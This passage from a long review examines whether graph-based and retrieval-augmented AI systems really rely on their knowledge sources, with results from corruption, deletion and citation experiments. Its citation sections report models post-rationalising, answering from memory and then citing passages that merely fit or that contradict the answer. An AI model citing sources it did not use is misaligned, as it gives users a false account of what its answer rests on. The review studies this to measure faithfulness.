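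The search also changed only the labels on the links, so the same pairs of concepts stayed connected. Raman and colleagues report that the resulting graph barely resembles the original in structure, but their measures compare the links of each relation type separately, so relabelling alone lowers the scores.

The pattern recurs in two systems that use a graph to recommend music and films. On a film dataset, RippleNet ranks an item the user wanted above one the user didn't 97.46% of the time with the true graph, 97.45% with every relation replaced, 93.42% with the links rewired and 91.30% without a graph. RippleNet seems to rely on which things are connected and hardly at all on how they are related.

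Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most, for questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the true graph scored about 0.36 for making sense on both benchmarks, but only 0.08 (CommonsenseQA) and 0.11 (OpenBookQA) for relevance. Paths from the corrupted graph scored about the same on CommonsenseQA and made less sense on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, and they rated a path for every answer choice, including wrong ones for which nobody would expect a relevant path. Still, the ratings suggest that many of these explanations were not even plausible.

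### A counter with about 3,000 weights

In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which parts of a graph network contribute to its accuracy. They applied a pruning method, which pushes unneeded weights to zero during training, to KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. Accuracy did not fall, and MHGRN's rose from 71.1 to 72.7 percent. In all three systems, the pruning removed nearly all of the layer that takes in the node embeddings, the vectors that represent what each concept means. The part that encodes the type of each link was hard to prune.

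From what was left, they built a much simpler graph module, the Graph Soft Counter:

1. A small network gives each link a number between 0 and 1. It takes account only of the relation and of what kind of node is at each end (the text node, a concept from the question, a concept from the answer, or another concept).
2. Every node starts at zero.
3. Each link adds the number of the node it comes from to its own number. Each node's new number is the sum of the links that arrive at it.
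4. The module repeats step 3 once. The text node's number is now the graph score.
5. The system adds the graph score to the text encoder's score.

In an example with invented numbers, a "causes" link has a value of 0.9 in either direction, and a link to or from the text node has a value of 0.2. For the answer "heavy rain", the concepts "flooding" and "heavy rain" each reach 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 in the first pass. In the second pass, the two links into the text node each carry 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3, for a graph score of 2.6. "Early closing" has no link to "flooding", so both concepts stay at 0.2, and the graph score is 0.8.

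If (umbrella, causes, flooding) is added to the graph, the answer "umbrella" also gets 2.6, because the module receives no information about which concept is which. A true causal triple and an absurd one count the same if they have the same relation and connect the question to the answer.

This module beats the far larger ones. With RoBERTa-large as the text encoder in every case, the accuracy in percent is:

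| Graph module | Trained weights in the module | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |

A still cruder version, which counts each kind of link and feeds the totals to a small network, scores 74.1 on CommonsenseQA. The Graph Soft Counter also does best when the graph contains only the concepts mentioned in the question and answer. Adding the concepts that connect them, which a chain of reasoning would need, doesn't help.

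QA-GNN may still do more than count, since two systems can behave alike while using different rules. Yasunaga and colleagues have some evidence that it does. On CommonsenseQA questions with words such as "not", QA-GNN scored 58.8 percent, compared with 54.2 for RoBERTa alone and 54.8 for MHGRN, and its score fell to 55.1 when they cut the links between the text node and the graph. The Graph Soft Counter's graph score can't reflect a "not", because its link values don't depend on the question's wording. In a separate trial, Yasunaga and colleagues trained QA-GNN on logical queries, such as which people are presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. It had a correct answer among its top three 40 percent of the time, against 15 percent for a language model alone. Graph networks can evidently learn to do more than count, but doing so seems to add little to their scores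 on these benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues say that their counter is interpretable, and in one sense it is far more so than the networks it replaces. Anyone can print the number on each link and redo the sum, so this explanation of the graph score is faithful by construction. But it explains little about causes. "Heavy rain" scores higher because more links of a favourable type connect it to the question, and nothing in the calculation represents how rain floods a street. The text encoder's score, which contributes most to the answer, is still opaque.

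### Random facts and Gaussian noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied related systems that insert facts into the text encoder itself. When a sentence mentions AT&T, such a system looks up AT&T in a knowledge graph and adds the facts it finds there, as extra words or as vectors. They trained five of these systems on tasks such as picking out medical terms. They compared facts that matched the text with randomly drawn facts and, in three of the systems, with Gaussian noise, which is random numbers with no content.

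| System and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| ERNIE, classifying names | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, answering questions from a passage | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

Across 12 datasets, F1 scores with matched and random facts were generally within a point of each other. Fu and colleagues' tables for the noise tests list some of the matched-fact scores under "random", but the scores are so close that this hardly affects the conclusion.

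Unlike Raman and colleagues, Fu and colleagues gave their systems random facts in training as well as in testing, so the systems could learn to ignore them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a system trained on true facts comes to depend on them, but it does show that the content of the facts accounts for almost none of the improvement. Fu and colleagues suspect that the insertions, true or not, act like data augmentation, which varies the training examples so that a network is less likely to memorise them. The scores without added facts come from earlier papers, so part of the improvement may also be due to differences in training.

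They then tried a smaller and cleaner source. Instead of the many facts about Grumpy Cat in Wikidata, a very large public knowledge graph, they added a single entry stating that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. On FewRel, a benchmark about relations between named things, the system scored 87.3 with matched entries and 83.4 with random ones, which is below the 84.9 of plain BERT, so it clearly responds to the entries' content on this benchmark. On Open Entity, the benchmark for classifying names, the difference was only 0.4. On TACRED, another relation benchmark, the difference was 5.5, but this is weak evidence because the random version's score varied so much between runs (a spread of 8.8).

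### Noisy graphs and easy questions

Defenders of graph-based systems can say that ConceptNet itself is full of errors. Raman and colleagues noticed that corrupting a relation sometimes corrected a wrong one by chance, and they suggest that tolerating bad triples could be useful where cleaning the graph is impractical. Fu and colleagues' pruned source supports the idea that a better graph would matter more. But if a system answers just as well from false triples, correcting them will rarely change its answers, which weakens the argument that people can repair hybrid systems.

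Another defence, which has considerable merit, is that the benchmarks are too easy to show what a graph can do. CommonsenseQA's questions come from ConceptNet, so a link between two concepts is a useful hint. Within a few years, language models could do as well without that hint: *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 71.0 percent on the same CommonsenseQA test without a graph, about the same as MHGRN's 71.1 percent with one.

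A graph helps much more on questions that ask for specific facts. In *Deliberation on Priors* (2025), GPT-4.1 alone has an F1 of 54.6 on WebQSP and 48.9 on CWQ, two benchmarks of factual questions about a knowledge graph. With a system that supplies paths from the graph, it reaches 80.1 and 69.4. These results only compare performance with and without the graph, so they show that the graph helps on average but not whether a false path would mislead the model.

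Fu and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning, the short final training on a particular task. Open Entity has only about 2,000 training examples, a small number for learning to use a graph with millions of entries. They acknowledge that adding facts during pretraining, the long first stage, has had some success. Current language models largely avoid this difficulty because they receive triples as text, which they already learned to handle during pretraining.

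### Corruption tests on current language models

The results change greatly when the model receives the graph as text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 triples. Some formed the answer path, the chain of triples that leads to the answer, and the rest were true facts about related things. Each answer received an F1 score between 0 and 1 for how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

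When Canedo told the models to use only the facts provided, they scored 0.579 with the correct graph and 0.005 with the graph from an unrelated question. MHGRN, by contrast, lost only 0.4 points out of 68 when every relation in its graph was wrong. In Canedo's test, replacing only the triples off the answer path with unrelated ones changed the score by 0.003, although those triples made up about half of the prompt's facts on average. The models' answers depended on the path, so a designer who prints the whole retrieved graph as the explanation includes many triples that hardly affected the answer.

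Much of this dependence comes from a sentence in the prompt, which determines whether the models bypass the graph, as they still can. With no facts, the models scored 0.035 under the strict instruction, because they mostly declined to answer, and 0.299 when Canedo let them use their own knowledge. When Canedo invited them to combine the graph with their own knowledge, they still scored 0.231 with an unrelated graph. That score came from memory, since they got 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others.

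Canedo's first analysis mixed up the effect of the graph with the effect of the strict instruction. It compared models that had both with models that had neither, and found that graphs hurt performance on questions that needed three or four steps. When both groups had the strict instruction, the graph helped at three steps and the result at four was inconclusive, so Canedo retracted the finding. Any deletion test that removes the graph along with the sentence about it has the same flaw.

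Some evidence also suggests that current models use the meaning of relation names. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, two of which show a code such as "P17" where the others show "country". On one-step questions, scores differed by up to 0.234 between formats, roughly according to whether the name was visible. Since those formats also differ in syntax, the evidence is only suggestive. A graph network that turns each relation into an arbitrary vector, by contrast, would not be affected by the name.

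An unrelated graph removes the right facts without supplying wrong ones, so it can't show what happens when the graph contradicts the model's memory. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by giving the open model Qwen3.5-35B the same 4,028 multiple-choice questions with five versions of the graph. The example in the table is the paper's question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. Each question has four options, one of which is that the information is insufficient.

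| Version of the graph | Answer that it supports | How often the model chose the supported answer, over all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete path | euro | 60.9 |
| Path with a link missing | insufficient information | 54.6 |
| Complete path, plus the franc as a former currency | euro | 59.3 |
| Complete path, plus well-connected things such as Europe | euro | 59.9 |
| Path that ends in the franc | French franc | 42.4 |

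These figures are for a system that consulted the graph for every question. The distracting facts made little difference, as in Canedo's test. The false path had a larger effect, and the model followed it on only 42.4 percent of questions. Some of the 60.9 percent with the true path probably came from memory as well, because memory and the graph agreed there. A model that sticks to "euro" may be behaving sensibly, but "Paris, France, euro" is then a poor explanation of its answer, since it would have answered "euro" without the last link. Pham and colleagues report only the share of supported answers, so it is unknown how often the model fell back on the true answer rather than chose another option.

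The 54.6 percent for the broken path probably overstates the model's ability to detect a gap, because about 99 percent of those graphs have the words "Unknown entity" where the missing part was, which is a strong hint. Pham and colleagues also added a small network that marks the most relevant facts for the model. It improved answers on complete graphs but lowered accuracy on broken paths from 55.4 to 47.4 percent. The remaining facts were still relevant to the question, and highlighting them made the model more likely to answer. Adding a component that assesses whether the facts as a whole are enough raised accuracy on broken paths to 67.9 percent, but the model then refused some questions that could be answered from the graph.

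Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, found a related fault in models with a knowledge graph, which are often highly confident even when the retrieved part of the graph is incomplete. They describe their remedy in the language of causal interventions, but they change only the prompt. They tell the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and check whether it gives the same answer again. Because the facts themselves stay the same, this measures how firmly the model holds to an answer and can't show whether the answer came from the graph.

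*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording how each answer was produced. An answer counts as structured if it came from a query run on the graph, as parametric if the language model produced it from memory, and as synthesis if the model chose among partial results from the graph. This is sensible to report, but for synthesis answers it doesn't show how much the partial results mattered, and only changing the graph would show that.

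All of these tests concern facts that a graph can record directly, such as a country's currency. Answering a causal question can also require judging a particular case. A graph may include the triple "heavy rain causes flooding", but whether rain flooded a particular town is a further judgement, which a model could get from somewhere else even if it followed the triple faithfully. None of the tests changes "causes" to "prevents" while keeping the rest of the graph the same.

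*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a user wants because it uses deletion to explain individual answers. The system finds a path through a medical graph, turns it into text for the language model, and then reruns the question with one entity, one relation or one whole triple removed. The part whose removal changes the answer most often becomes the explanation. Each explanation takes about 20 calls to the language model, compared with more than 60 for a method that deletes words from the retrieved text. The published counts cover only the deletions that had an effect, broken down by type, so they don't show how often deletions had an effect.

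Balanos and colleagues give the example of a medical exam question about a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which in turn left the lungs underdeveloped. The task is to name this type of pattern. The correct answer is "a sequence", but the system chose "an association". Its path included persistent pulmonary hypertension, a lung condition of newborns, and when they deleted that condition, the model switched to "a sequence". In the explanation for the user, the condition is then described as the most important one "for answering the question".

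The deletion did find something the answer depended on. But a user would read that sentence as support for the answer, when the condition had steered the model away from the right one. Even that is not certain. Deleting only the relation between the condition and the low fluid also produced "a sequence", while deleting the low fluid as well brought back "an association". Deletions leave broken sentences, and the model may have been reacting to those. Balanos and colleagues plan to try adding false links next, which would keep the sentences whole.

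## Retrieved documents: whether an answer rests on the source it cites

Many hybrid systems look up ordinary text instead of triples. In retrieval-augmented generation, the explicit module is a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a hospital's guidelines, and the answer comes with citations to them. If someone asks such a system why a town flooded, it goes through four steps:

1. A search program compares the question with short passages, often about 100 words long, into which the designers have cut the documents. It may count shared words or compare vectors that represent meaning.
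2. It returns the best few matches, often five.
3. The system numbers these passages and puts them in the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to cite them.
4. The language model writes an answer and puts a passage number after each statement.

A model produces the number of the passage it cites in the same way as the words of its answer, by predicting what comes next. The four steps don't require the model to cite the passage it used, or to use one at all. If it writes "Heavy rain flooded the town" and cites passage 2, readers will assume the answer came from passage 2, but it may not have.

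### Support and origin

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model answering that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage contains that fact, and another is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. But a model that learned the capital in training can answer without using either passage and then find one that fits, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. If it cites the first passage, its output is identical to the faithful one, so nobody can tell the two apart by reading them. If it cites the nightlife passage because the word "Berlin" is in it, the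 citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful.

Some readers only need the cited passage to support the answer. A person who wants to know the capital of Germany can check the first passage and ignore how the model arrived at its answer. Whether the answer came from the passage matters more to someone who corrects a document and expects the answers to change, as with repairs to a knowledge graph. It also affects how strong the citation is as evidence, because a model that searches for a passage to fit its answer may skip passages that contradict it.

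### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite sources, on real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57 percent if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 percent if it had been cited for something else.

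Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted phrase. The control matters most for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. Without the phrase, 100 percent of these passages are still among the citations, because the experimenters chose passages that the model had cited. The rates of 79 to 90 percent with the phrase are therefore less alarming than they look on their own.

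When Khan and Bhuyan planted a phrase in a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web text. The control rate for such passages is practically zero, so the planted phrase explains the whole effect. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

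This is good evidence that a model can choose its citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and changed only the passage number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and one of them did contain the planted words.

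They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from this model, using rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The agents worked from fixed passages and couldn't search, so training might still help in their normal use. But the rewards never depended on the citations, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

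van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that decides whether to cite. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal states between the two runs. They measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. Early layers seem to mark that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question, and this mark later affects the decision to cite. The internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

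They also made the model add more than 90 percent of its missing citations by amplifying the parts they had found, with almost no effect on its answers. So answering and citing seem to be at least partly separate in the model. The analysis covers one small model and very simple questions, and comparing the bracket with the full stop cannot always show whether the model is being pushed towards citing or away from ending the sentence.

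### Changing the fact in every passage

Changing the fact in the retrieved passages tests more directly where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. The model is following the passages if it gives the false number and relying on its weights if it repeats the original.

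When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967" and cited two of them. When they dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it answered with the correct year, 1977, but cited three passages that gave 1952. Among the cases that the test could decide, the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept the original number in 1.2 percent, the largest one tested in 13.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.7 percent. The four larger models still cited passages in 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as when they followed the passages.

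These rates depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues first edited only the body of each passage and left titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics" alone, so a model could still read the true year there. This roughly doubled the measured rate. Qwen2.5-7B also kept the original date more often when the edit was larger, in 4.6 percent of cases when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the test partly measures how believable the edit is.

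The passages may not have produced the rest of the original answers. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages. In 191 of those, it switched to the false number after the edit, so the passages could evidently control these answers. But before the edit, the passages and the model's weights both pointed to the right number, and either may have been enough to produce it.

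Many designers check citations with a second model trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. Abbas and colleagues found that four such checkers did about as well as guessing at identifying answers that came from memory. They attribute this to the model citing a passage that agrees with the answer it gave from memory. This is a problem in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would find support for a post-rationalised citation. But it can't explain this result, because the experimenters had removed the original number from every passage. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result also shows that these checkers are bad at spotting wrong numbers.

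The method works only on answers that contain a number to replace. On ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for longer explanations, only 132 of 800 answers did, so the method provides much less evidence about answers that explain why something happened than about answers that give dates.

### When models follow the passage and when they follow memory

Early results on false passages seemed to conflict. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answers about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that argued for a false answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. Swapping a name leaves details about the original person in the surrounding text, which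 can make the passage look wrong. The models also changed between the two studies, so the passages probably don't explain the whole difference.

Jeripity Venkata gave five recent models 450 questions, mostly about who made films and books, and paired each question with a passage of one false sentence. The table shows what percentage of the time each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

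| Model | False passage alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The instruction had the largest effect for most of the models. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. The subject's popularity also had an effect. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false answer 95.3 percent of the time for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, and 71.7 percent for those with the most.

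Some of this deference is reasonable, because the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without a passage. But in a version where the prompt merely reminded Claude of its earlier answer, it still followed the false passage on 93.2 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found much more resistance with a prompt that warned the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7 percent of the time on events from before its training data ended, and 92.0 percent of the time on later events, about which it could know very little.

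Lai and Huang then tried a prompt that told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as the main basis for the answer. On the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers to 74.8 percent. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because it declined to answer. On a set of later events, telling models to prefer the passage, without asking them to check it, raised the rate of false answers in all five models tested.

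There is less agreement about which facts models stick to when a passage contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least likely to change a model's answer on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. The questions in that study were mostly about settled facts, such as a film's director, for which the number of edits is a poor indicator of whether the answer has changed.

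### Why a dependent answer can be a worse one

The model dated the iPhone to 1967 because the passages did, so its citation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. The 1977 film answer is right, but the passages it cites contradict it. A designer who rewards only dependence on the passages will therefore get a system that repeats the passages' errors.

Rewarding accuracy alone has the opposite problem. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and telling the model to prioritize its own knowledge. This restored 98.9 percent of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages barely changed. That is clearly better for someone who only wants correct answers about well-known events. But a model with this instruction is freer to answer from memory, so its citation of a true passage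 is weaker evidence that the answer came from that passage.

Whether a model should favor a retrieved document or what it learned in training depends on which is more reliable. A designer may want the model to follow a hospital's current drug guidelines even when they conflict with its training, but following pages from an open web search in the same way would be risky. In either case, a system could report a disagreement instead of resolving it without telling the reader. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the source's false number but also gave the number it had learned in training and flagged that the source looked wrong, which tells a reader more than a citation does.

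### Removing passages one at a time

Replacing a fact everywhere shows whether the passages as a group can control an answer, but not which passage did so. The usual method for that is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one passage and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score of passage A = log P(answer, given all passages) − log P(answer, given all passages except A)

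This breaks down when passages overlap. Suppose a system answers "heavy rain" from two news reports that both blame the flood on rain, with these invented probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "heavy rain" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.97 |
| B only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

A and B each score only 0.01 in natural logarithms, but removing both lowers the log probability by 0.49. Someone who saw only the separate scores would conclude that neither report mattered. Such overlap is common because the search program picks passages for their similarity to the same question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) acknowledges this and uses a different measure, the Shapley value.

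The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a passage over every order in which the passages could be added. In the example, adding A first raises the log probability by 0.48, and adding it second raises it by 0.01, so A gets about 0.245. B gets the same, and the two add up to the joint effect of 0.49. The model has to score the answer for every combination of passages, 32 for five passages and over a million for twenty, although sampling can reduce this number.

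Researchers disagree about whether duplicates should get credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that credits a passage only for what the model can't recover from the others, so two copies of one report each get almost no credit. This helps decide which passage the system can drop, but it would be a misleading explanation of the answer "heavy rain", since the model may have read the answer in either copy.

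No way of dividing the credit solves the problem that a model may already know the answer. If the model in the example were already 97 percent sure of "heavy rain" without any passages, every score would be close to zero, whether or not it had used the reports. Abbas and colleagues tested how well leave-one-out scores distinguish answers that came from memory from those that came from passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that removes many random combinations of text, reached 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

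Comparing the model's predictions at the position of the disputed number, with and without passages, worked better, averaging 0.79. But fewer than half of the answers this method flagged came from memory. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it detects what information a model has stored but doesn't show whether the model used that information to answer.

An experimenter could put a different false year in each of several overlapping passages and check which year the model's answer repeats. This would show which passage the model follows when they conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree.

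### CARA: choosing evidence by its expected effect

In *CARA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of removal earlier, while the system is still deciding what to retrieve. Their system searches knowledge graphs whose entries have text descriptions. In their example, someone asks which medicine a patient should avoid. A search for similar wording may return a long note about the patient's current medicines, when the useful record is just "Allergy: amoxicillin".

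For each candidate piece of evidence, a language model gives three scores between 0 and 1. Consequentiality is how much adding the evidence would help to answer the question. Essentiality is how much would be lost without it. Path consistency is how well it continues the search so far. With the settings that worked best, the total is:

total = 0.25 × consequentiality + 0.25 × essentiality + 0.5 × path consistency

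Liu and colleagues call the first two scores causal relevance, meaning an effect on the ability to answer. *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "causal" for the logical dependencies and sequences of events that a text describes, such as what led to a citywide blackout. Evidence can be causal in one sense but not the other. The allergy record determines the answer but describes no chain of events, while a detailed account of what caused a blackout may not help a model that could answer without it.

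CARA seems to find better evidence. On questions about scientific papers, it ranked a correct item first 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent without the scoring step. The answers improved less. Across three datasets, their scores for similarity to reference answers rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points out of 100. The same language model wrote both the reference answers and the system's answers, so this measure is less independent than it appears.

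Liu and colleagues also report that CARA's answers are more faithful than those of its closest rival, meaning that the retrieved text supports more of CARA's claims. Wallat and colleagues call this correctness. An older system called KAR scored higher than CARA on this measure for the paper questions (86.6 percent against 82.6), although its answers were less similar to the reference answers (33.0 against 40.2).

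The main weakness for attribution is that CARA gets these scores by prompting a language model to estimate the effect of removing evidence, without actually removing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate may be wrong. The prompt also calls for a low essentiality score when equivalent evidence is already on the search path, so a second report giving rain as the cause would score low, as it does in leave-one-out. Finally, the scores concern what someone would need to answer the question, but the model that writes the answer may be able to answer without that evidence.

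## ExplicitLM: a readable store of facts inside the network

ExplicitLM puts the store inside the network, whereas a retrieval system adds documents to the prompt. Lookups therefore happen during the model's calculation, and training can improve them along with the rest of the network. In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that this design lets people read and correct the facts a model stores, and gives them "unprecedented transparency" into how the model uses those facts.

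### How a layer finds one entry in a million

The store, which Yu and colleagues call a memory bank, has one million entries. Each entry is a row of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a short fact such as "The Eiffel Tower stands 324 meters tall." Every layer of the network reads from the same bank. The designers fill a fifth of the entries with checked facts from Wikipedia and freeze them so that training can't alter them. The other four fifths are trainable, and Yu and colleagues intend them for implicit patterns such as grammar and loose associations between ideas.

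To look something up, a layer turns the text so far into a vector called a query. Each entry has its own vector, called a key, and the layer searches for the entries whose keys best match the query. Comparing the query with a million keys at every layer would be slow, so ExplicitLM uses product keys, which consist of two halves. There are only 1,000 different first halves and 1,000 second halves, and pairing every first half with every second half gives the million keys.

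1. The layer splits its query into two halves as well.
2. It scores the first half of the query against the 1,000 first halves, and the second half against the 1,000 second halves.
3. An entry's score is the sum of its two half-scores, and the layer keeps the 16 entries with the highest totals.

Instead of a million sums, the third step needs only 256, one for each pair formed from the best 16 first halves and the best 16 second halves. An entry whose first half ranks 17th or lower can't be in the top 16, because 16 other entries have the same second half and a better first half. Most of the work is 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors, which take about as much computation as 1,000 full-length comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a bank 100 times larger would need only about ten times as many.

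The second stage chooses one of the 16. An all-or-nothing choice makes training difficult, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same entry on top and gives no hint of which changes would help. ExplicitLM deals with this through a method called Gumbel-Softmax. The layer adds a random number to each candidate's similarity to the query and passes on only the winner. But when the computer adjusts the weights, it acts as if the layer had passed on a blend of all 16, in which candidate *i* has the share

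share of *i* = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all 16 candidates)

Here s is the similarity, g is the random number, and τ sets how strongly the blend favours the leading candidate. The random numbers let other candidates win sometimes, so training can reveal a more useful one. They are large compared with the similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. Under the formula as printed, a candidate with a similarity of 1 is less than three times as likely to win as one with a similarity of 0. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they turn the random numbers off after training.

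### A model with the facts against a model without them

Yu and colleagues compared ExplicitLM with an ordinary network on three tasks. In object prediction, the network fills in the missing item in a fact. In relation reasoning, it identifies how two named things are related, and in fact verification, it judges whether a statement is true. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Training samples | Ordinary network | ExplicitLM |
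|---|---|---|---|
| Object prediction | 10,000 | 7.9 | 28.4 |
| Object prediction | 100,000 | 56.8 | 80.9 |
| Relation reasoning | 10,000 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| Relation reasoning | 100,000 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Fact verification | 10,000 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| Fact verification | 100,000 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

The first row is probably the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. Each object-prediction question offers one right answer and five wrong ones, so guessing would score about 17 percent. The ordinary network scored less than half that, which suggests it had not yet learned the task. The gain of 24 points with 100,000 samples is better evidence.

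All the test questions come from the frozen entries, and the team kept those facts out of the training data. ExplicitLM therefore had the tested facts in its memory bank, while the ordinary network did not have them. Because only one model had the facts, the comparison can't show that a memory bank is a better place for them than the weights.

Even so, the ordinary network reached 91.9 percent on relation reasoning. It must have inferred most of those answers from general patterns, or from related text elsewhere in its training. ExplicitLM contains the same kind of network, so it can presumably also answer most of these questions without using the bank. The team also did not train a version with random entries in the bank. That control would have been useful, because Fu and colleagues' systems did about as well with random facts as with matching ones.

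### Hits, misses and one intervention

Yu and colleagues also recorded whether at least one layer had retrieved a relevant entry, which they call a hit. On relation reasoning, across five training sizes, the model had a hit on 65 to 71 percent of the questions it answered correctly and on 21 to 37 percent of those it got wrong. They conclude that successful retrieval "directly contributes to task performance".

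This is a correlation, and easy questions could produce it. If a fact concerns two famous things, the lookup may find it easily and the network may also be able to answer without it. The percentages also look different when turned around. For the model trained on 100,000 samples, they imply roughly the following for every 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant entry retrieved | 658 | 17 | 97% |
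| No relevant entry retrieved | 269 | 56 | 83% |

The model got 83 percent right when it had retrieved nothing relevant and 97 percent right when it had retrieved a relevant entry. If retrieval caused this whole gap, supplying a relevant entry every time should raise overall accuracy from about 93 to 97 percent, a gain of nearly 5 points.

Yu and colleagues ran something close to that experiment. In the two layers where hits were most common, they replaced the top-ranked candidate with the entry most relevant to the correct answer. Accuracy on relation reasoning rose by 1.75 points, from 90.5 to 92.25 percent, a little over a third of the gain the correlation would predict. The average gain across all three tasks and three training sizes was 2.1 points. Easy questions probably explain part of the shortfall, but the other layers also kept using the entries they had retrieved.

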